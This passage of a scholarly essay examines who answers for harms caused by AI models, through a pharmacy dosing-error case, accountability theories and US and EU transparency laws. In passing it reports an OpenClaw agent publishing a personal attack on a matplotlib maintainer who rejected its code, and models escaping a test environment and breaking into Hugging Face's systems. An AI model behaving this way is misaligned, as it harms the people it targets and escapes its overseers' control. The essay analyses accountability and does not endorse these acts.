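Suppose the pharmacy's developer knew its model's error rate of one in ten thousand and told the pharmacy to have a pharmacist check every reply. The pharmacy dropped the check to save money. If the occurrence is the patient's injury, the method gives these results:

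| Actor | Cause of the injury? | Duty beforehand | Control and knowledge | Is the injury attributable to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Yes, through its model's error | Test the model on doses, warn the pharmacy, correct errors | Chose to release the model and knew the error rate | Yes; blame depends on whether release was reasonable given the check |
| Pharmacy | Yes, by dropping the check | Have a pharmacist read every reply | Chose to drop the check after a clear warning | Yes, and it is at fault |
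| Patient | Yes, by taking the tablets | Take the drug as the doctor prescribed | Acted freely but had little reason to doubt a pharmacy | No |
| Model | Yes | None, only the task of answering | Not a moral agent, on Porter and colleagues' view | No |

The method is most useful for seeing which facts matter. If the developer had known the error rate and not disclosed it, the pharmacy might have had no reason to think the check important, and most of the responsibility would move to the developer. If the pharmacy had introduced the error by training the model further on its own leaflets, the developer could say that it didn't cause the error and couldn't have foreseen it. That excuse would be weaker if the developer had encouraged such training without explaining how to test the result.

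Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant answers six hundred questions an hour, and the one pharmacist on duty must check every reply. She would have six seconds for each. Porter and colleagues hold that it is unfair to impose a duty nobody could feasibly carry out, such as safely taking over a self-driving car in under ten seconds. A developer that insists on such a check, knowing how busy pharmacies are, shifts the blame to the pharmacist without making its model much safer.

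Attribution also depends on which occurrence is in question. The decision to release the model is attributable to the developer alone, and the decision to drop the check is attributable to the pharmacy alone. People who disagree about who was responsible for "the accident" may have different occurrences in mind. Some chains are much shorter and involve no deployer who could share the responsibility, as when a developer's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

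### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They consider groups of people and AI agents whose outputs feed into one another, and ask whether anyone could divide the responsibility for an outcome among the members fairly. They require four things of a fair division:

- **Attributability:** only members with a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
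- **Foreseeability:** no member's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member receives more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to one.

They also assume three things about the group. Each AI agent acts partly on a policy that follows human wishes and partly on a policy of its own. A member can predict an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some causal effect on that outcome. Any feedback loop settles into a single stable state.

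Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how much the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest such product in a feedback loop, and n is the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both a person and an AI agent. They argue that no member of the loop can foresee the loop's results with a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability requirement then limits each member's share to 1 − Λ, so the n shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

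In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the three shares add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Audits and oversight boards cannot close this gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

Few real systems are likely to be over the threshold yet. Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a hospital with five physicians and three AI agents has a Λ of 0.175, far below the threshold. Their example of a trading firm comes close, at 0.62, and crosses it only when they manually raise the agents' autonomy. In a third example, officials review what AI systems draft and nothing flows back to the systems, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply when a patient asks a pharmacy's assistant one question and leaves. Tibebu and Shemtaga say their experiments, which use 3,000 randomly generated groups, check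 the model's consistency and do not test it against deployed systems.

More basically, the theorem fits developers badly. Its proof gives no share to anyone outside the loop because an outsider's actions do not change the rules by which the members behave, but an AI developer sets those rules when it trains the model. If it had trained the model differently, the loop would have produced something else, so the developer has a causal effect and could take some of the missing share. The assumption about two policies is also doubtful for models that learn everything from data. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that it is less natural for such models, though they offer a weaker condition in its place.

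The requirements are also open to question. If a driver races through a village with a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and he does kill someone, the foreseeability requirement limits his share to a thousandth, which can't be right. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold also depends on the members' probabilities adding up to at least one, which they usually won't for a rare harm.

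Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to one, so a larger share for one member leaves less for the rest. Du and Chen (2026) drop this requirement in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of AI agents. They grade each cause by how much else would have had to be different for that cause to decide the outcome, and the grades need not add up to one. On their formula, the model's error, the missing check and the patient's trust would each score a full 1, because removing any one of them would have prevented the injury.

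The theorem suggests that in a tight loop of very autonomous agents, the people inside the loop may be unable to bear all the responsibility for the outcome. That is a good reason to consider the responsibility of the companies that built and connected the agents.

### What practitioners say

Nguyen and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They claim that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible, using Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. They began with 15 academic papers and then reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal specialists and seven worked on the social side of AI, with six years' experience on average. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and personal contacts.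 One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the group discussed disagreements.

The result is a list of twenty conditions under which accountability fails. Several restate the problem of many hands. One condition, that people who build AI are often unaware of the ethical and professional standards meant for them, came only from the interviews, where the researchers coded it in twenty passages. The complaint that companies escape scrutiny by calling AI inevitable or too complex to govern was common in the papers but rare in the interviews. The interview counts come from conversations with a small, hand-picked group, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against using them to measure how common each condition is.

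Nguyen and colleagues then applied their list of 20 conditions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had offered code to the maintainers of matplotlib, a popular programming library, and when they rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of them. The agent had a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could work out who was running it. Using three public sources, the researchers found that 17 of the 20 conditions were present.

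The case doesn't show that accountability was impossible. The agent had an operator throughout, but that person was hard to find. The line "You're becoming someone", addressed to the agent in OpenClaw's default template, is also attributable to whoever wrote the template. Many of the other conditions can change: companies can put less weight on profit, and engineers can read the standards. A model's inability to feel punishment matters only to people who want to punish the model. Nguyen and colleagues allow that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes, so their claim is weaker than it first sounds and implies that people should work on the arrangement's design.

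### Naming owners and keeping records

A developer can settle some of these questions before release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can do this. The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that following it helps a developer demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act but is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

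Under Commitment 8, developers that sign the Code must decide who inside the company is responsible for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as a model that helps people carry out serious cyberattacks. The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, divides the work into four parts and describes one way of assigning them that counts as enough:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
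- Senior executives, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks that their departments create.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor, or someone in a similar position, assures the board that the measures are adequate.

Small and medium-sized companies may use simpler arrangements. All signatories must give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

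This directly addresses the problem of many hands, because a head of product who owns a risk cannot later say she assumed someone else was dealing with it. Naming an owner can also create a scapegoat, which is presumably why the Code pairs the duty with resources. If an owner cannot delay a release, she lacks control over the risk, and a harm would be no more attributable to her than to the pharmacist with six seconds per reply. The Code's wording leaves developers room to get this wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on the division of roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and it gives developers a detailed checklist. A wrong dose at a single pharmacy would probably not count as a systemic risk, so a developer would have to choose to extend the same system to ordinary harms.

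Records can help show whether the knowledge condition is met. For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, signatories must keep a description of how they tested it, the results and the safeguards they used. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk. After a serious incident, they must document the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, and keep those records for at least five years. An investigator could use these records to establish whether the developer had seen the dosing error before release, instead of relying on what its staff remember.

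When several AI agents act together, ordinary logs may not be enough to establish what caused a harm. Du and Chen note that these logs often don't establish who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing. They cite a benchmark on which the best log-reading methods identified the agent that caused a failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. In Audita, every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals them so that later tampering can be detected. It then replays the incident without a suspected cause to see whether the harm would still have happened.

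The replay is exact only if investigators can run the same models under the same conditions, which they usually cannot do with a commercial model on the developer's servers. Audita also covers only what passes through the recorded channel. It could show that the model wrote "once a day" and that no pharmacist replied, but an investigator would need the company's own files to learn why the developer had thought the model ready for pharmacies. Under the Code, the developer must show those files to the EU's AI Office on request, but the patient can expect at most a published summary.

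## Who may demand reasons from a developer, and what counts as an answer?

Whether a developer owes an injured patient its reasons, and not just a published summary, depends on who is asking, whom they ask and what they ask about. A doctor has to explain a prescription to the patient who takes it and to the colleagues who review her work. She doesn't have to explain it to a stranger at a party, and she doesn't have to discuss her religion even with the patient.

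### Having to answer without being liable

Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, builds a theory of criminal law on this relation. He takes responsibility to mean answerability to those with the standing to call one to account, and he separates it from liability. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must first prove that the defendant committed the offence, for example that she knowingly lied under oath as a witness. She then has something to answer for, but she can still avoid conviction if someone had threatened to kill her unless she lied. Duff says such defences "block the transition from responsibility to liability". Duarte D'Almeida, who quotes this phrase in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong*, thinks it misdescribes how the law divides offences from defences. Even if he is right, the distinction between responsibility and liability is useful outside the courtroom, where people often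 have to explain an accident that turns out not to be their fault.

Once a patient shows that a developer's model gave the wrong dose, the developer must answer for the error, but it can avoid blame by proving that it took adequate precautions.

It matters a great deal who has to speak first, because the patient can't prove that the developer was careless without test results that only the developer has. If the injury alone is enough to call for an answer, the developer must produce its evidence or leave people to conclude that it has none. But the threat of liability can also make honest answers harder to get, because anything the developer admits may help the other side in a lawsuit.

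### What it takes to hold someone to account

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is stricter than everyday use of the word, but the consequences can be mild. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a complaint put right, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can itself be a consequence.

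Bovens was writing about public institutions, which face at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each applies its own standards, which he calls "the problem of many eyes". An AI developer has a similar problem. A court may ask whether it broke the law, an auditor whether it followed its own safety policy, and a patients' group whether the model should be used in pharmacies at all. An answer that satisfies the auditor may be useless to the patients. Bovens is least sure about social forums, such as charities and interest groups, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

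Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply his definition to AI and identify three conditions that answerability requires:

- **Recognised authority.** One party gives another a task, and the second accepts that the first may ask how it went. Without this, any report is a favour.
- **Interrogation.** The actor is open to scrutiny from outside. An actor that answers only to itself is not accountable at all.
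- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor and evaluate what the actor does, so the actor cannot use its power however it likes.

The first condition fits the pharmacy, which chose the developer's model and can ask how it performs. It fits the patient poorly, because the patient never gave the developer a task. If only those who delegate a task could demand reasons, developers would answer to their customers and investors but not to the people their models might injure. Novelli and colleagues avoid this result because they allow the forum to be someone other than whoever delegated the task, so a legislature could give patients or a regulator the right to ask. This does not settle whether patients have a moral claim before any law gives them one.

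### Four questions about any disclosure

These accounts suggest a test for anything a developer discloses about a harm or a decision:

1. **To whom is it addressed?** There should be an identifiable person or body with a right to receive it.
2. **Does it give reasons?** It should justify what the company decided, as well as describe what the model did.
3. **Can the addressee question it?** Someone who receives an evasive reply should be able to ask again.
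4. **Does anything follow from a bad answer?** The consequence might be a fine, a lost contract or serious public criticism.

The table applies the test to five things the developer might do after the wrong dose.

| Disclosure | Addressee | Reasons? | Open to questions? | Consequence of a bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email from customer service saying the company is sorry and takes safety seriously | The patient | No | No, if nobody reads replies | None |
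| Blog post defending the decision to release the model | Nobody in particular | Yes | No | Bad publicity, perhaps |
| Technical notice about dosing errors | The pharmacy | Causes, but perhaps no reasons | Usually | The pharmacy may cancel its contract |
| Reply to a regulator's written demand | The regulator | Yes, if the regulator asks for them | Yes | An order or a fine, if the law allows one |
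| Meeting with the patient and an independent expert, whose findings the company has agreed to accept | The patient | Yes | Yes | The expert may find against the company |

The reply to the regulator may do well on all four questions even though the patient never sees it, so the test has to be repeated for each person or body that might be owed an answer.

The fourth question is about enforcement. A company that explains itself fully and honestly to a patient who has no power over it has given the patient the reasons it owed, but on Bovens's definition nobody has held it to account.

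### Explanations for the people acted upon

Most writing about responsibility for AI focuses on whether the agent had enough control and knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) turns to the person affected by the agent's actions, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". One of his examples is a judge who keeps someone in prison longer on a model's recommendation but cannot explain that recommendation. The judge doesn't fully know what she is doing, which is already a failure of responsibility. She also fails the prisoner, who is entitled to ask why. She would still fail the prisoner if she understood the model perfectly but refused to explain.

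Coeckelbergh places the duty to explain on the people who develop and use AI. Technical methods for explaining a model's output are valuable because they help those people give explanations. He also recommends asking the people affected what sort of explanation they need, and he allows others to ask for an explanation on behalf of anyone who can't.

Coeckelbergh makes a good case that being acted upon gives someone a ground for asking for reasons, but he does not settle how large or direct the effect has to be. After an air crash, his principle covers the passengers, their families and friends, the crew and the airline's managers. He also mentions people who pay more for food because of automated trading, and it is hard to believe that each of them may demand reasons from the programmer.

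In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh defends a narrower claim. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model Washington, D.C. introduced to evaluate teachers after setting out to improve its schools in 2009. The city used the scores to help decide whom to fire, and fired teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

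Vredenburgh bases her argument on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests within an institution. People need to have a say in its rules, plan their lives around them and challenge mistakes. This matters most when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, as many employers, lenders and government offices do. A right to explanation must also protect this interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable.

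She uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence is a poor substitute for an explanation. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they could not tell from a test score alone that anything was wrong.

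A more difficult problem is giving people explanations they can use at a reasonable cost. A detailed explanation may be too complex for most people, and a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for the main rules behind a decision and the reasons for them, with free help from experts. Even one rule can be enough to reveal an error. An Australian government system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew that rule could see the problem without reading the code.

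For Vredenburgh, people hold this right against the institution making the decision, which in Washington was the city, not the research firm that built the model. They may therefore be unable to demand reasons from the developer. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) consider an office using software built to serve its designer's goals first. They argue that if the public can question the office but not the designer, answerability is only formal. A deployer can hardly explain a decision well unless the developer has explained the model to it.

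The right to an explanation also applies less well to a patient given the wrong dose than to a worker who was fired, because the patient was not trying to satisfy anyone's rules. Vredenburgh's point about challenging mistakes still holds for the patient.

Other philosophers deny that people have a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to get or a worse way to protect people than the alternatives. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjust decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. They also object that defenders of the right expect more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people want may be impossible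 to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

These are strong objections to demanding an explanation of every output. If an audit showed that a model had stopped making dosing errors, future patients would be safer whether or not anyone could say why the errors had occurred. But the people who decided to release the model had reasons, which do not have to be extracted from a neural network. An injured patient also cannot learn from a better error rate why the company accepted the risk. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but Taylor notes that lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

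### Answering for harm without fault

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. His argument doesn't depend on the power of an institution. He calls this kind of moral answerability "strict" because it doesn't require fault, and he credits Duff with first proposing that answerability could be strict.

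Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver takes every reasonable care but still runs over and kills a child. Kiener holds that the driver must answer for the death because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable, since the accident does not reflect his judgement.

Kiener's argument starts from what the driver ought to do after the accident. He borrows John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach and didn't should take them another day, or at least apologise. The lorry driver did all he could to avoid an accident, but it happened anyway. If he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's parents and add to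 their injury. He ought to acknowledge his part, tell them what happened from his side and assure them that he was careful. The parents may ask for this even if they already know that he wasn't at fault. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases, but admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

Strict answerability differs from strict liability, because Kiener's driver can avoid both blame and a duty to pay by proving that he took care. He can also answer briefly, for example by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

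If a developer tests its model thoroughly and the model still gets the dose of one brand of tablet wrong, the developer may not be to blame. On Kiener's account, the developer still owes the injured patient an answer, because its model contributed to a type of harm that the developer had a duty to guard against.

The comparison with the driver is imperfect. His words matter to the parents partly because he is a person visibly shaken by what he did, while a company could put the same words in a form letter. But the patient also wants to know what happened and whether anyone took care, and a company can provide that information. It should also have to take questions, since a careless company can claim to have done its best as easily as a careful one.

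### Too many people to ask

Kiener applies his view to an imaginary case in which a self-driving car crashes in fog. Carol designed the car's software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash. In his view, adding contributors doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, because responsibility isn't divided among them. This contradicts the requirement in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem that shares of responsibility add up to one.

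Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, or it may be reasonable to ask somebody else first, but they still have an obligation. Someone who designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation has nothing to answer for in this crash, because the system did not contribute to it.

Kiener concludes that AI creates "responsibility abundance" rather than a responsibility gap, because so many engineers, testers, managers and users contribute to what a system does. Holding all of them answerable is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can voluntarily take responsibility, which gives others permission to question that person without treating them unfairly.

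The dilemma seems less serious for questioning than for punishment. Carol has little to complain about if investigators question her before Dan, but she would have a real grievance if a court punished her alone for what they both did. A company can also answer on behalf of its staff. Bovens observes that courts and regulators often treat an organisation as a single actor, which spares them having to establish which official did what. He thinks it fairer to judge individuals by their own contributions for blame and punishment, but an injured patient who wants to know what happened should be able to start with the company. The developer, the pharmacy and perhaps a data supplier would still each have a reason to refer the patient to the others. If the developer took responsibility in Kiener's sense, the patient would at least have someone to ask first.

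One weakness in his argument is the assumption that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general duty to guard against its usual risks. This is plausible for the company that sells the model, but much less so for a volunteer who wrote a piece of free software years earlier and has never heard of the product that now contains it.

A deeper objection is that strict answerability is not moral responsibility at all. *Strict Moral Answerability*, a 2024 article by Kiener, responds to the charge that the phrase is a contradiction in terms. Smith's account also raises the objection, because it holds people answerable for things that reflect their judgement, and a careful lorry driver's accident does not seem to. The objection matters less for AI developers, because a developer that releases a model knows that it will sometimes be wrong and judges the risk worth taking. The developer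 can nearly always be asked to defend that judgement.

Critics can also accept strict answerability but say that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that these critics must explain why anyone would still need blame once people had a fair and workable way to demand answers. He adds that blame is still appropriate when the answers reveal a fault. This is a good reply about blame, but it doesn't cover redress, since the patient would still have a hospital bill to pay after getting an answer.

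### Bystanders and the public

If the patient faints at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the cyclist has the same kind of claim to an answer as the patient, even though the cyclist never used the assistant. The model's error contributed to both injuries, and a developer that lets its model answer dosing questions should expect some errors to endanger other people. If anything, the cyclist's claim is stronger, since the patient at least had a chance to check the label. Kiener also gives a claim to the family of a victim who dies.

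Other patients may have received the same wrong answer and noticed the mistake in time. Kiener's condition doesn't cover them, because they weren't harmed, but he doesn't present it as the only way of becoming answerable. Coeckelbergh includes people whom a decision could affect. It seems right that these patients can ask how often the model makes such errors and why the company thought the rate acceptable. They have no similar claim to the details of someone else's injury.

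The general public's claim to demand reasons needs a different argument, because most people have no personal stake in a given wrong dose. One possible argument comes from criminal law, where Duff thinks that some wrongs concern everyone as fellow citizens and that wrongdoers answer to the public through the courts. This argument might apply if a developer hid a dangerous defect, but it would not apply to an ordinary mistake.

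In another argument, summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar holds that the public must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary. A developer that decides which medical questions its model will answer for millions of people has influence similar to a government's, although people can usually go elsewhere. To the extent that the developer governs what people can do, they have a claim to know its rules and the reasons for them.

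Loi and Spielkamp distinguish two ways for an institution to answer to the public. It can publish information for everyone, as in a transparency report, or open itself to auditors who act on the public's behalf. Auditors can read confidential files and ask follow-up questions, which ordinary readers cannot do, but the public then has to trust the auditors. After examining 16 sets of guidelines for AI in public administration, Loi and Spielkamp concluded that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what their audits are for.

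Their argument starts from democratic self-government, under which officials act in the name of citizens. A private developer acts only in its own name, so the public's claim against it is weaker and depends more on what legislatures require. A rival company that is merely curious about the model has no claim. A journalist may have no personal claim either, but can ask on behalf of people who do.

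### When the developer does not know why

The patient will probably first ask why the assistant said "once a day". The truthful answer may be that nobody knows because, as Coeckelbergh points out, even the people who build a machine-learning system may be unable to say how it reached a particular output.

Researchers can sometimes partly explain an opaque model by using a method Vredenburgh describes. They build a simpler model with explicit rules, then check whether it gives the same results as the opaque one on new cases. This shows roughly how inputs relate to outputs, but not how the opaque model produced a given result. The method is more promising for a credit score than for an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language. The pharmacy's developer could instead run thousands of similar questions and report which ones produce the error. The developer should not present the resulting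 pattern as the established cause of the patient's answer.

Sincere reasons are not always an adequate answer. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for the post. She truthfully says that it seemed the fairest and most accurate method in the time she had. But her poor training left her unaware of the software's limits, and they argue that no reasonable person should find her reasons satisfactory. They also think blaming her would solve nothing, since her managers decided on her training and workload. A developer that says it believed its model was safe, but skipped the tests that would have shown otherwise, is in a worse position than the employee because it chose to skip them.

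As Kiener says, being answerable doesn't require a detailed explanation of what happened. The pharmacy's developer could truthfully tell the patient that it cannot say why the model produced that reply, but that it knew that roughly one in ten thousand dosing answers was wrong. It could add that it accepted that rate because pharmacists were supposed to check every reply, and that it never asked whether they had time. This answer gives the patient the company's reasons and reveals a fault without explaining the model's internal workings.

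The patient could then ask why the company let a model give medical advice when it could not explain the model's mistakes. The company may have a good answer. Coeckelbergh suggests that people should probably not expect more explanation from AI developers than from anyone else, and a pharmacist who misreads a label may not be able to say why. If the model made fewer dosing errors than pharmacists do, that would be a serious argument for using it, but the developer could honestly make that argument only if it had measured both error rates before release.

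## Do transparency reports answer the people affected?

A patient who gets no reply from the developer of the pharmacy's model can still read whatever the company publishes about it. Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish documents about their models' risks. The European Union also requires documents, but most of them go to officials and business customers. The American legislators were mainly worried about disasters, which limits what a patient can learn from the documents published under their laws.

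### What three states make developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53* (2025).

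Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

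Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and give people a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

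New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, repeats most of these duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. This difference in wording may not produce longer documents. A more useful difference is that a new office inside New York's financial regulator can add publication requirements without new legislation.

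Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, finds that all three use the same computing and revenue thresholds and impose very similar publication duties. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm and makes large developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says this format is meant to make claims about models easier to verify. The state's framework and audit duties do not start until January 2028.

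### What officials see and the public does not

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others. It requires no public report for a model that the company uses only internally or shares with outsiders mainly for testing. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

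This is a serious omission, because a model can harm outsiders before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. An organisation that an unreleased model attacks may have no public document to consult.

SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same words. These grounds are reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon could help someone else do it. But the developer makes the first judgement about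 what is necessary, and readers have no procedure for contesting it.

The European Union's Code of Practice has a transparency chapter for every developer of a general-purpose model. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, covers technical documentation that the AI Act requires for the AI Office and for businesses that build on a model. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer must give the AI Office the current version on request, and must give businesses the information they need within 14 days unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The Code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it.

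A European pharmacy that built its own assistant could therefore ask the developer for documents and clarifications, but its patients would depend on the pharmacy to pass them on.

### What an injured reader would learn from a system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy. This rating, the policy's highest, means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself.

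Suppose an agent running on Astra broke into a small company's server and destroyed its customer records. The owner would learn from the rating that OpenAI knew the model was capable of this kind of attack. That bears directly on whether the harm was foreseeable and therefore attributable to the developer. But the owner would find no rating for the risk of the model escaping human control. California law also doesn't require OpenAI to explain why it thought release was worth the danger.

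Suppose the pharmacy's assistant ran on Astra. The patient could count on finding the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. If OpenAI had warned against using the model for dosing advice, the patient could ask the pharmacy why it did so anyway. However, SB 53 does not require a developer to publish how often its model gets doses wrong.

The reason is the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, and only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A model that gets one dosing answer in ten thousand wrong might endanger a hundred patients a year. Even if all of them died, the risk would fall outside the definition,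 because each death would be a separate incident and bad medical advice isn't one of the listed behaviors.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is similarly limited. It covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk and about whether it follows its own framework. A misleading claim about the model's accuracy on prescriptions would be illegal only under another law.

A company may publish more than it has to, and SB 53 encourages this. But the patient needs specific information. A model could score well on medical questions on average and still be weak on questions about tablets taken once a week, and the developer might discover this only by testing for it.

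A disclosure works as an answer if it is addressed to someone, gives reasons, can be questioned and has consequences when it is bad. The table applies this test to the main documents.

| Document | Who receives it | Reasons? | Open to questions? | Consequence of a bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework, in the three states | The public | Only for changes to the framework | No | The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks it |
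| Transparency report, in the three states | The public | Not required | People can contact the developer, which has no duty to reply | The attorney general can sue a large developer if the report is missing or incomplete |
| Summary of risks from internal use | A state office | Not required | New York and Illinois require a named contact for officials | The attorney general can sue if the company fails to send it |
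| Illinois audit report | The public, with redactions | For departures from the law's requirements | The auditor can ask; readers cannot | The attorney general can sue if the company skips the audit or breaks its framework |
| EU documentation and risk records | The AI Office on request; business customers get part | Records of key decisions may contain them | The AI Office can ask for more | A fine, if the company has broken the AI Act |

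The patient can read the framework and the transparency report but cannot make anyone explain them. Officials and auditors can ask more questions, but the patient may never hear the answers. All three states require developers to give people a way to contact the company, but an email address that nobody answers would probably satisfy the rule.

These documents are more useful to readers who aren't looking for a personal explanation. A researcher, a journalist or a rival's safety team can use them to compare a company's promises with its later conduct, as a small nonprofit did in September 2026.

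### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, which describes itself as a watchdog for the AI industry, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini reported the accusation on 14 September.

It rests on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the new law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also promised to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk and to apply the safeguards for that tier.

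OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in any of their system cards, and no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, the Midas Project pointed out, does not assess loss of control. Only three weeks earlier, the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models broke into Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

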